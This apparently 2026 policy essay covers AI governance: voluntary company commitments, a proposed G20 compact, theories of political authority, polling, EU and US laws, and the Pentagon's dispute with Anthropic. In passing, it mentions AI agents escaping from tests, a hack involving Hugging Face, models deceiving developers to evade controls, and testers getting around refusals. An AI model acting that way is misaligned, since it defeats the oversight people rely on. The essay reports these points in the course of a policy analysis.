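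Trump and major AI executives signed voluntary controls, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes Trump calling the agreement "almost like a constitution", but unlike a constitution, it has no courts to enforce it.

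The September text contained no dates, but officials set some when they met the six companies again on 3 December. By 31 December each company has to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Preventing this is a reasonable priority after the Hugging Face incident.

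The second meeting made it possible to see which companies fall behind. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges are still voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it very little access and still meet the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI may have little left to do, since they announced arrangements with outside assessors in October and November. The accord may have prompted these arrangements, or the companies may have already planned them. A better test of the accord is whether Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX give outside assessors access.

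### Burnham's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on an AI compact. The Straits Times lists his principles as control, transparency, independent verification of AI development and making the most of the benefits. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

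The G20 is a good size for negotiating a compact on frontier AI. It includes the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, as well as India, Japan, South Korea and the EU. It is much smaller than the gathering in New Delhi, and a British prime minister will control its agenda for a year. But its declarations are not binding, and members normally adopt them by consensus. They can go ahead without an absent government, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025 when the United States boycotted the summit. However, a compact without the United States would leave out most of the companies that matter.

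Every member could agree to the principles of control, transparency and benefits, because each government can decide what they require. Independent verification is much harder to agree on, because outsiders would have to see what a company is training and how it contains its tests, and both Washington and Beijing would suspect the inspectors of spying. Burnham has not said who would verify what. A compact with three vague principles and one modest inspection scheme would be more useful than a declaration on all four that nobody can check.

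### Would it have happened anyway?

Companies may promise only what they already intended to do. Three of the sixteen Seoul signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The promise to publish therefore required nothing new of them.

Seven others published a framework only after Seoul, and the timing suggests the summit influenced them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. If each had published when it was ready, the dates would have been more spread out. Some would probably have written a policy eventually, but the Paris deadline made them write one sooner.

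Companies that rush to meet a deadline can produce thin documents, though. xAI's document was a draft, which the company took another six months to finish. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, reported a week after the Paris summit that the signatories had fallen short of their commitments.

It is harder to tell whether a published policy changes what a company does. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined earlier promises that the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The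 average for protecting models' trained parameters from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The low score for security is partly misleading, because a company may keep good defences secret and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. But the high scores don't prove that the promises worked. Companies that signed first tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. These may be the companies that cared most about safety to begin with. Wang and colleagues concluded that the White House should have created some way to monitor the promises, and recommended that companies report after six months on what they had done. The 2026 accord is an improvement because it has auditors and a board review, but so far it doesn't require their findings to be made public.

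Public promises have at least given critics a standard to judge companies by. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the details of its safety tests. Google denied this and faced no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

The promise to stop is the most vulnerable to competition. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to halt training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. Anthropic faced the same problem as the developer that expects to lose £20 million by delaying alone. A summit at which sixteen companies promise to stop should ease that fear, but only if each company believes the others, and Anthropic had little reason to believe its rivals.

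The summits' greatest effect on companies may come through law. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo from before the Paris summit, credits the series with providing a basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can use that code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so the safety frameworks that some of them volunteered at Seoul are now part of how a regulator judges them. European officials might have written similar rules without Seoul, but they would have found it harder to argue that the rules were practical if ten companies had not already been following similar ones.

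### What a government adds

People who hold no public office have long brought scientists together on dangerous technology, sometimes with better results than governments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to handle experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They had already voluntarily paused the riskiest work, and they agreed on stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The rules lasted because the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976. Such a condition would not bind frontier AI developers in the same way, because they do not need government grants.

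The Future of Life Institute, a charity, chose the same place for a meeting on AI in 2017. Participants agreed on 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The endorsers included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. No one was responsible for following up, and the companies they lead have been racing each other ever since.

The Pugwash conferences, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957, brought together American, Soviet and other scientists when their governments were barely talking about nuclear weapons. The scientists could explore ideas, such as using sealed seismic stations to detect underground tests, without committing their governments. Historians give the conferences some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but governments had to negotiate and sign it.

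The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest equivalent today. Since October 2023 they have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants named specific red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The scientists did not have to enforce these limits, which is partly why they could agree in a few days on the kind of limit that governments have failed to agree on since the Seoul summit.

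Private conveners are often quicker and franker, and can discuss limits that a minister would be afraid to mention. But a government can bring in other governments, which rarely negotiate with a charity. It can also threaten to legislate if companies refuse, and keep officials working on the subject between meetings. The staff and money behind the AI Safety Institute and the Bengio report were arguably Britain's most useful contribution, more so than the Bletchley Declaration, because they supported work that continued after the summit.

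### Is a middle power the better host?

A country with few leading AI developers has an advantage as a host because nobody suspects it of writing rules to help its own companies win. Britain got the American and Chinese governments to endorse the same text in 2023, and South Korea and Britain got American, Chinese and Emirati companies to sign the same promises. Neither the United States nor China has managed this as a host. The White House accord includes only American companies. When China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home, the United States showed no interest. Chinese hosts have had more success with scholars than with Western governments. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, recruited British, French and German experts for the report by Qiao and colleagues, which states that it represents no country's position.

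A middle power like Britain has little to offer companies or threaten them with. Trump could convene six companies twice in ten weeks because Washington can regulate them, buy from them and decide which chips they may export. Britain depends on the companies' goodwill and on American tolerance. The White House showed how fragile that tolerance is when, in September 2026, it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

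The two kinds of host therefore suit different tasks. Britain is well placed to get rival governments to accept common facts, or a method of inspection that neither would accept from the other, but it is badly placed to make OpenAI follow the result. Burnham's compact will affect what happens inside an AI company only if the American government adopts its terms at home, perhaps by writing them into the accord, and the Chinese government does something equivalent. Containment of AI agents would be a good place to start, because it is a weakest-link problem and no government gains from letting an agent escape from a test.

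## Which questions about AI public authority can settle

Even if the United States and China both adopted Burnham's compact, someone would still have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Whoever decides needs legitimate authority, meaning the right to decide for others, as well as extensive knowledge of the model and the means to stop the company.

A virologist who warns that a laboratory is leaking viruses gives the staff good reason to believe it, but cannot order them to close the laboratory. A public health inspector may know less about viruses and still have the right to close it, and the staff must then comply even if they think the inspector is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls someone like the virologist a *theoretical authority*, whose judgement is a reason to believe something. The inspector is a *practical authority*, whose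 orders are a reason to act.

### Better decisions or an equal say

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority has to serve the people under it. According to his *normal justification thesis*, an official normally has authority over people if following the official's orders would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. An AI developer, for example, already has good reason not to let its agents break into hospitals. If fewer agents would escape its control under a regulator's containment rules than under its own, the regulator has authority over it on containment. The developer should then follow the rules without reassessing each one, because it would lose their benefit if it reconsidered them whenever they were inconvenient.

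The regulator may judge better than the developer even if it knows less about the developer's own models. Raz pointed out that people also judge badly because of bias or weak resolve, and a company with a release date to meet is prone to both. A more serious difficulty is that his test applies person by person and subject by subject, so an exceptionally careful developer might owe the regulator no obedience, and every developer would claim that exemption.

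The thesis also seems to give authority to the wrong people. Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, objected that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, yet the adviser has no right to demand obedience. One answer that fits Raz's theory is that political authorities, unlike advisers, can coordinate people. If Apollo Research told OpenAI to wait, OpenAI's rivals would carry on, whereas a government can make every company wait. This explains much of the difference, but Apollo would still seem to have no right to command the industry even if every company happened to obey it.

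The American philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) argued in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that people will always disagree about what justice requires, and that limited experience biases everyone's view of it. Nobody can therefore prove to everyone that a particular policy treats them as equals, but people can see whether they had an equal say in choosing it. A fair vote gives a legislature the right to decide, and people who lose have a duty to obey, because disobeying would put their own judgement above everyone else's. A majority loses this authority if it takes away some people's vote, basic liberties or minimum income.

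Suppose a panel of scientists could time the release of AI models so that fewer people died and the benefits were greater than if Parliament chose the dates. The panel would have a strong claim to decide under Raz's test. Christiano would have it advise Parliament instead, because scientists have no special standing to say how much danger people should accept in return for better medicine.

A compromise would be to give AI researchers extra votes. Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, pointed out that extra votes for the educated, which Britain once allowed, may imply only that their judgement is better, not that their interests matter more. Christiano replies that people would dispute any test of competence, so those who failed it would have good reason to suspect that their interests counted for less. His reply is convincing for AI because many of the best-qualified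 researchers work for the companies whose products they would be voting on. Estlund also rejects rule by experts, but because reasonable people could object to any way of choosing them.

The two theories can be partly combined. Christiano wants citizens to choose a society's aims and say what it should give up when they conflict, while experts work out how to achieve them. Once Parliament has set the aim, Raz's test works well for a regulator, which should have power over companies only if it achieves that aim better than they would by themselves. But the theories conflict when a legislature fairly chooses a policy that nearly every expert thinks is a mistake. Raz thinks people who would do better by ignoring the policy may not be bound by it, while Christiano thinks they usually are.

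### Fact, value, coordination and expression

A government cannot settle by vote or decree whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, because that is a question of fact. But it can pay for tests, make companies cooperate with them and decide who may see secret information. When experts disagree, it may also have to choose which estimate to act on, and officials should be ready to change that estimate after the next test.

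How much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it, are questions of value. Suppose two ways of releasing a model would each cause ten expected deaths a year. One spreads the risk evenly across the country, while the other puts nearly all of it on patients in hospitals with old software. A scientist can calculate the expected deaths under each plan but cannot show which plan is fairer. A public vote can settle which plan to follow, even though some people will still think that plan unjust.

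However, the vote includes only some of the people at risk. Patients in the small state have no vote in the developer's country, and a majority there cannot accept a danger on their behalf. Under Christiano's argument, a legislature therefore has much more authority over risks to its own people than over risks to people abroad.

Some decisions are coordination problems, in which several answers would work as long as everyone chose the same one. Suppose half of developers grade security incidents from 1 to 5 and the other half from A to D. A hospital that receives warnings from both has to work out whether a 4 is worse than a C. Either scale would work, so any organization that people accept can choose one, including NIST or an industry association. Raz thought the ability to solve such problems was a major source of governments' legitimacy, and perhaps the main one.

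The choice matters more when one standard is more expensive. If the numbered scale required £5 million of monitoring software, a large developer could easily pay, but a small one might close. Choosing the scale would then also mean deciding who should bear a cost, and an association run by large developers should not decide that alone.

The values that a model expresses, such as its view on whether abortion is wrong, are much harder for a government to settle. The American philosopher John Rawls held that a state may coerce people only under basic principles that reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. His idea of *public reason* is that people should defend such principles with reasons that other citizens could share. A law that made every chatbot condemn abortion, or defend it, would fail this test. It would also restrict what developers may publish and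 what users may read. But a ban on giving out instructions for making a nerve agent would pass easily, because people of every religion have reason to want protection from poisoning. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so applying his idea to chatbots extends it.

Christiano objects that leaving people's deepest beliefs out of the law also imposes on them. People who think stem cell research kills persons must live in a society that allows it and contribute to a state that protects it. He thinks this can be as oppressive as living under a ban one rejects. Estlund answers that a ban coerces people, whereas the lack of one does not.

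Estlund's distinction is persuasive for speech, but it leaves a few developers free to choose what their models tell millions of people. A government can limit that power without choosing the models' values itself. For example, it could require developers to publish the instructions they give their models about political subjects and to let users change them.

### A disputed release

Suppose a British law lets a minister delay the release of an AI model. Public testers report a 2% chance that, in the year after release, someone will use a new model to make a biological weapon and kill 20,000 people. The developer puts the chance at 0.2%. Both agree that the model would save about 200 lives a year by helping doctors find diseases earlier, and that three more months of work on the model's safeguards would cut the risk by three-quarters. During those three months, 50 people would die whom the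 model would have saved.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected deaths if released now | Expected deaths if delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers: 2% | 400 | 150 (100 from misuse, 50 from the delay) |
| Developer: 0.2% | 40 | 60 (10 from misuse, 50 from the delay) |

The experts should find out why their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Perhaps the testers got around the model's refusals in six hours and assumed that a terrorist could too, while the developer assumed that it would notice and block the account. A third team could check by trying the same attack from an ordinary customer's account. The experts do not need to agree on an exact figure, only on whether the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 300, because above that level the delay saves more lives than it loses. They may recommend a delay, but should make clear that the recommendation depends on a judgement about acceptable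 risk as well as on their tests. If they still disagree, they should report both estimates with the reasons for each.

If the minister delays the release and the developer is right, the expected loss is 20 lives. If the minister allows it and the testers are right, the expected loss is 250. A minister who cares only about the number of deaths should delay if the testers have more than about a 7% chance of being right. Parliament could have told ministers to give extra weight to catastrophes, or to people who gain nothing from the model. The minister may decide that the benefits justify a 2% risk and defend that choice in Parliament, but may not lower the risk estimate to 0.2% because the economy needs the model.

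A standards body could make the next dispute easier to resolve by choosing one method for estimating misuse, including how long testers may spend attacking a model's safeguards. Several time limits would be reasonable, but the estimates would be easier to compare if everyone used the same one.

If the developer sued, a court could properly decide whether the law gave the minister this power, whether the developer had a fair chance to reply, whether there was real evidence behind the 2% and whether the minister had treated rival companies the same way. Judges should not replace the minister's view of how much risk is acceptable with their own. But if the minister had also told the developer to stop the model from criticising the government's health policy, judges would have good reason to strike out that condition, because it restricts speech and does nothing to prevent an attack.

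The developer has no right to decide alone how much danger strangers should face from its product. It may still challenge the estimate, decide how to improve the safeguards, and delay the model's release for longer than the minister requires or never release it. It may also decide what opinions the model expresses, if any.

### Whom the public wants in charge

Many Americans distinguish between testing models and making rules for them. In a Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. 54% wanted the government to make the rules, 53% wanted companies to make them together, and 16% would let each company write its own.

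Americans also prefer the government to the companies when the two disagree. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 49% said the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 16% said the companies should, and 35% were not sure. About 80% supported letting the government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". That wording makes the choice easier because it treats the risk as already established.

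Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey taken during a public dispute between Anthropic and the American government over a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 56% of respondents said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Among Republicans, whose party held the White House, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic.

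People can want the government to have power over AI without trusting the politicians who would use it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI and 39% said neither main party could be trusted to do a good job. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a survey in which people could pick three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation with 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of the options.

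For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 who they would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as the systems become more capable. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a type of organisation, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody. The question was also about running AI systems, so the answers do not show who people think should regulate them.

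Results for companies vary even more with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a spring 2026 survey reported in Fathom's *AI Governance*, 61% trusted tech companies to govern AI, compared with 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. People may think better of a familiar company than of its chief executive. Fathom also found that 83% supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. But only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI, while 41% preferred that the US keep full control of its own path.

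YouGov asked people in Britain how to prevent incidents like the escapes from AI companies' tests. Stricter government regulation of testing had 61% support, compared with 42% for independent audits before release and 24% for self-regulation.

### Why acceptance is not enough

These surveys show whose decisions people would accept, not who has a right to make them. Social scientists often follow the German sociologist Max Weber in calling a government legitimate when the people under it accept its authority. Sargent and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they argue that AI rules need public support to work. That is a reasonable claim about effectiveness, but people can accept an authority because it has misled them. An AI agency that hid every failed test would be abusing its position even if 90% of the public trusted it.

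A government can also have the right to decide even when few people like its decisions. Trump's powers come from his election and the law, so his 31% approval on AI does not reduce them, and 80% approval would not extend them. A survey cannot replace a legislative vote, because respondents choose from a pollster's list, usually without hearing the arguments, and nobody can hold them to account for the result.

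Low trust still matters. Christiano once thought it was enough that experts pursued the aims citizens had chosen. He later accepted a critic's point that citizens also need good reason to believe the experts are doing this, and a way to respond when they are not. Citizens do not need to understand the science themselves if rival experts and political parties have an incentive to expose serious mistakes. This is an argument for letting outsiders check a public AI laboratory's results wherever secrecy allows.

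### An undemocratic government with excellent experts

A one-party state could have the best AI safety laboratory in the world. Its scientists could find dangers that everyone else misses, its orders could have prevented several disasters, and nine in ten citizens could trust it. High trust also exists in real countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia, where political systems vary widely, have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI.

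The laboratory's findings are credible at home and abroad if other scientists can check them. Its scale for grading incidents would be as useful as one from a democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that even the Nazi state may have had authority over traffic.

On Raz's test, a developer in this country should also obey orders to contain its agents if those orders work better than its own precautions. But Christiano uses an extreme case to show that good results from obedience do not create authority. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will do it worse than anyone else. He has most reason to slow production, and he does so by following their orders. It would be absurd to conclude that the Nazis have a right to command him.

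The developer is in a better position than George because it and the government both want to prevent a disaster. It therefore has a strong reason to obey the order, and arguably owes compliance to the people its agents could harm, whether or not the government has a right to give the order.

Raz also required that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that this condition causes problems for Raz's theory, but the condition identifies a real weakness in the one-party state. If the government censors bad news and imprisons critics, the laboratory's record may look excellent only because the government hid the failures.

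The government has a much weaker claim to decide how much risk people should accept. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggested that an autocracy could treat people as equals if it produced just results. Christiano answers that, because everyone's judgement is so biased, people with no say have good reason to think that their interests do not count equally. A government's scientists might predict perfectly how many people would die if it tested a dangerous AI agent on hospitals, but the government might still choose hospitals in a province it distrusts. It would have even less right to control the output of AI models, because people could not learn about those hospitals from a chatbot that was barred from criticising the ruling party.

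A democracy can be in the same position on a single decision. If a British minister at a secret meeting accepted a 2% risk of a biological attack and Parliament never found out, voters would have had no more say in the decision than the citizens of the one-party state.

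## Where government power over AI stops

A legislature may have the right to limit how dangerous AI models can be but be unable to enforce the limit. The developer may be in another country, the constitution may protect the developer's work, or officials may not know the model exists. A better law would remove some of these obstacles and others would require a treaty, but neither can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

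### What governments can compel

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, and the AI Act lets it demand access to their source code for this purpose. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw or recall it, and back these orders with fines. The Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could avoid it only by giving up its European customers.

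American states demand much less.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

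Under these laws a company largely sets its own safety limits, and can be penalized for hiding or ignoring them or for concealing an accident. None of the three states has set up a regulator to approve models before release. The fines are also small. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which take in $1 million in less than a day.

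The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it on that ground. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could still be disputing whether an incident meets those conditions when the 15-day reporting deadline passes.

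Congress could override all three state laws with one federal statute. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curb state regulation of AI, but a president cannot repeal a state's law by order.

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI would need legislation to gain a right of access to models. Such a law would help if a company were reluctant to give access, but the events of September 2026 suggest that it would help much less if the American government were reluctant.

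### British testers and American models

In September, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations, not to AISI. On 22 September, the day Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

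The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with what happened in April, when AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, unless American agencies had already finished their review.

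The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and every additional tester adds to the risk of a leak. But the request did nothing to protect American systems from models already on sale. Kelly (2026) reported the request in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* three days after the companies launched their models. AISI could test those models as any customer could, but it had lost the chance to find problems before release.

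Anthropic seems to have complied. It said it was working with the American government to give more partners access to Mythos 5.1, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied, because it declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign that Washington was softening towards international safety work, but the White House gave no explanation. AISI is said to have lost access for 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have waited longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had already held that model back.

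The White House made a request, not an order, but the companies had recently seen what might follow a refusal. In June the administration had told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kerry, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). The government and the company disagreed about whether Fable 5 was safe to deploy. Anthropic withdrew it from everyone, including Americans (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). This may have been the only practical way to comply, because a company with millions of users cannot easily check their nationality.

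The Commerce Department lifted these restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the change as part of a volatile approach that undercuts global safety. The department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Suppose Parliament banned the sale of any frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it, and the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to send its next model abroad. Anthropic could not sell that model in Britain and obey both governments. Its staff and offices are mostly in the United States, so it would obey Washington and leave the British market. British hospitals would lose a useful model, and AISI would still have nothing to test.

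The EU has the same problem, although its larger market gives companies more reason to lobby Washington on its behalf. An agreement between governments could do more than a British or European law. The United States might promise, for example, that AISI would receive each model within ten days of the start of the American review. A treaty would be harder for a later president to abandon than an informal promise, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

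### Approval without a law

Congress gave the executive the power to control exports, but the administration has a much weaker legal basis for its influence over who may use new models inside the United States.

An executive order in June 2026 asked for a voluntary framework under which developers would "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to powerful models, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company objected to making such vetting "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release.

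On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. Until then the developers had chosen. Anthropic shared its Mythos models with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government now had to approve both programmes' partners. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases, as reposted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House also called participation voluntary.

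Both accounts could be accurate. No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model in the United States, so the government has no legal approval to give. But if a company asks before each release and waits for the answer, the effect is much the same as a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the GPT-5.6 episode made government approval a formal practice. CNBC's claim about partner lists relies on anonymous sources, but OpenAI said publicly that it had limited a launch at the government's request.

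A company refused a licence under a statute can usually demand reasons and go to court, but one that has agreed to a government request has little to appeal against. A hospital that the government leaves off a list of trusted partners may never learn why, and rival developers cannot tell whether officials are treating them alike. If officials favoured a political ally, people would have no published standard by which to show it.

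Informal power also works only on companies that want something from the government. OpenAI has good reason to do as the White House asks because it wants federal contracts and permission to sell abroad. The White House has no such influence over a Chinese developer that publishes its models for anyone to download.

Congress could remove this limit by passing an ordinary law that sets out which models need approval, what officials must test, how long they may take and where a company can appeal. The difficulty is political. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, and the White House Accord of September is voluntary too. The administration also wants to be able to change its mind quickly, as it did twice in June and again in October, and a statute would make that harder.

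### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even when a statute gives them power, American officials must act within the Constitution. Two courts have disagreed about whether the defence department did so when it punished Anthropic for refusing to lift restrictions on how the military could use Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Department of Defense used Claude or block any use. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for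 autonomous killing and that the law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

The department had a reasonable argument as well. An elected government should decide, within the law, how its armed forces fight, and a supplier that can forbid particular uses has some control over military operations. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

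The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not accept the offer. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

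Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she also held that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. The department could still choose another AI supplier, and Anthropic had never disputed that.

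Lin's reasons were mostly about evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three measures. It relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, but the government later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Straight after the designation, an official told Anthropic that a deal was "very close", which was odd if the government suspected the company of sabotage. When Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

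The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached nearly the opposite result on the other statute. On 25 September it voted 2 to 1 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court had shown the same deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

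On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with another federal court over the same events gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

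For now, an American government can clearly stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes. How much further it can go is unsettled, and the answer matters for safety. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its product than the government did, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Citizens rely on experts outside government to expose its mistakes, and those experts will be less willing to do so if their employer could lose its federal business as a result.

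Congress could narrow the procurement statutes and require notice before any exclusion, but it could not authorise officials to punish criticism, because no statute can override the First Amendment. A treaty could not authorise this either, because the Supreme Court established in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot take away constitutional rights.

### Are a model's answers speech?

Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic's executives said in public. It did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects what Claude says, a question that American courts have not settled.

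In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the makers of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to it for months, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept this argument at an early stage and let most of the case continue. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

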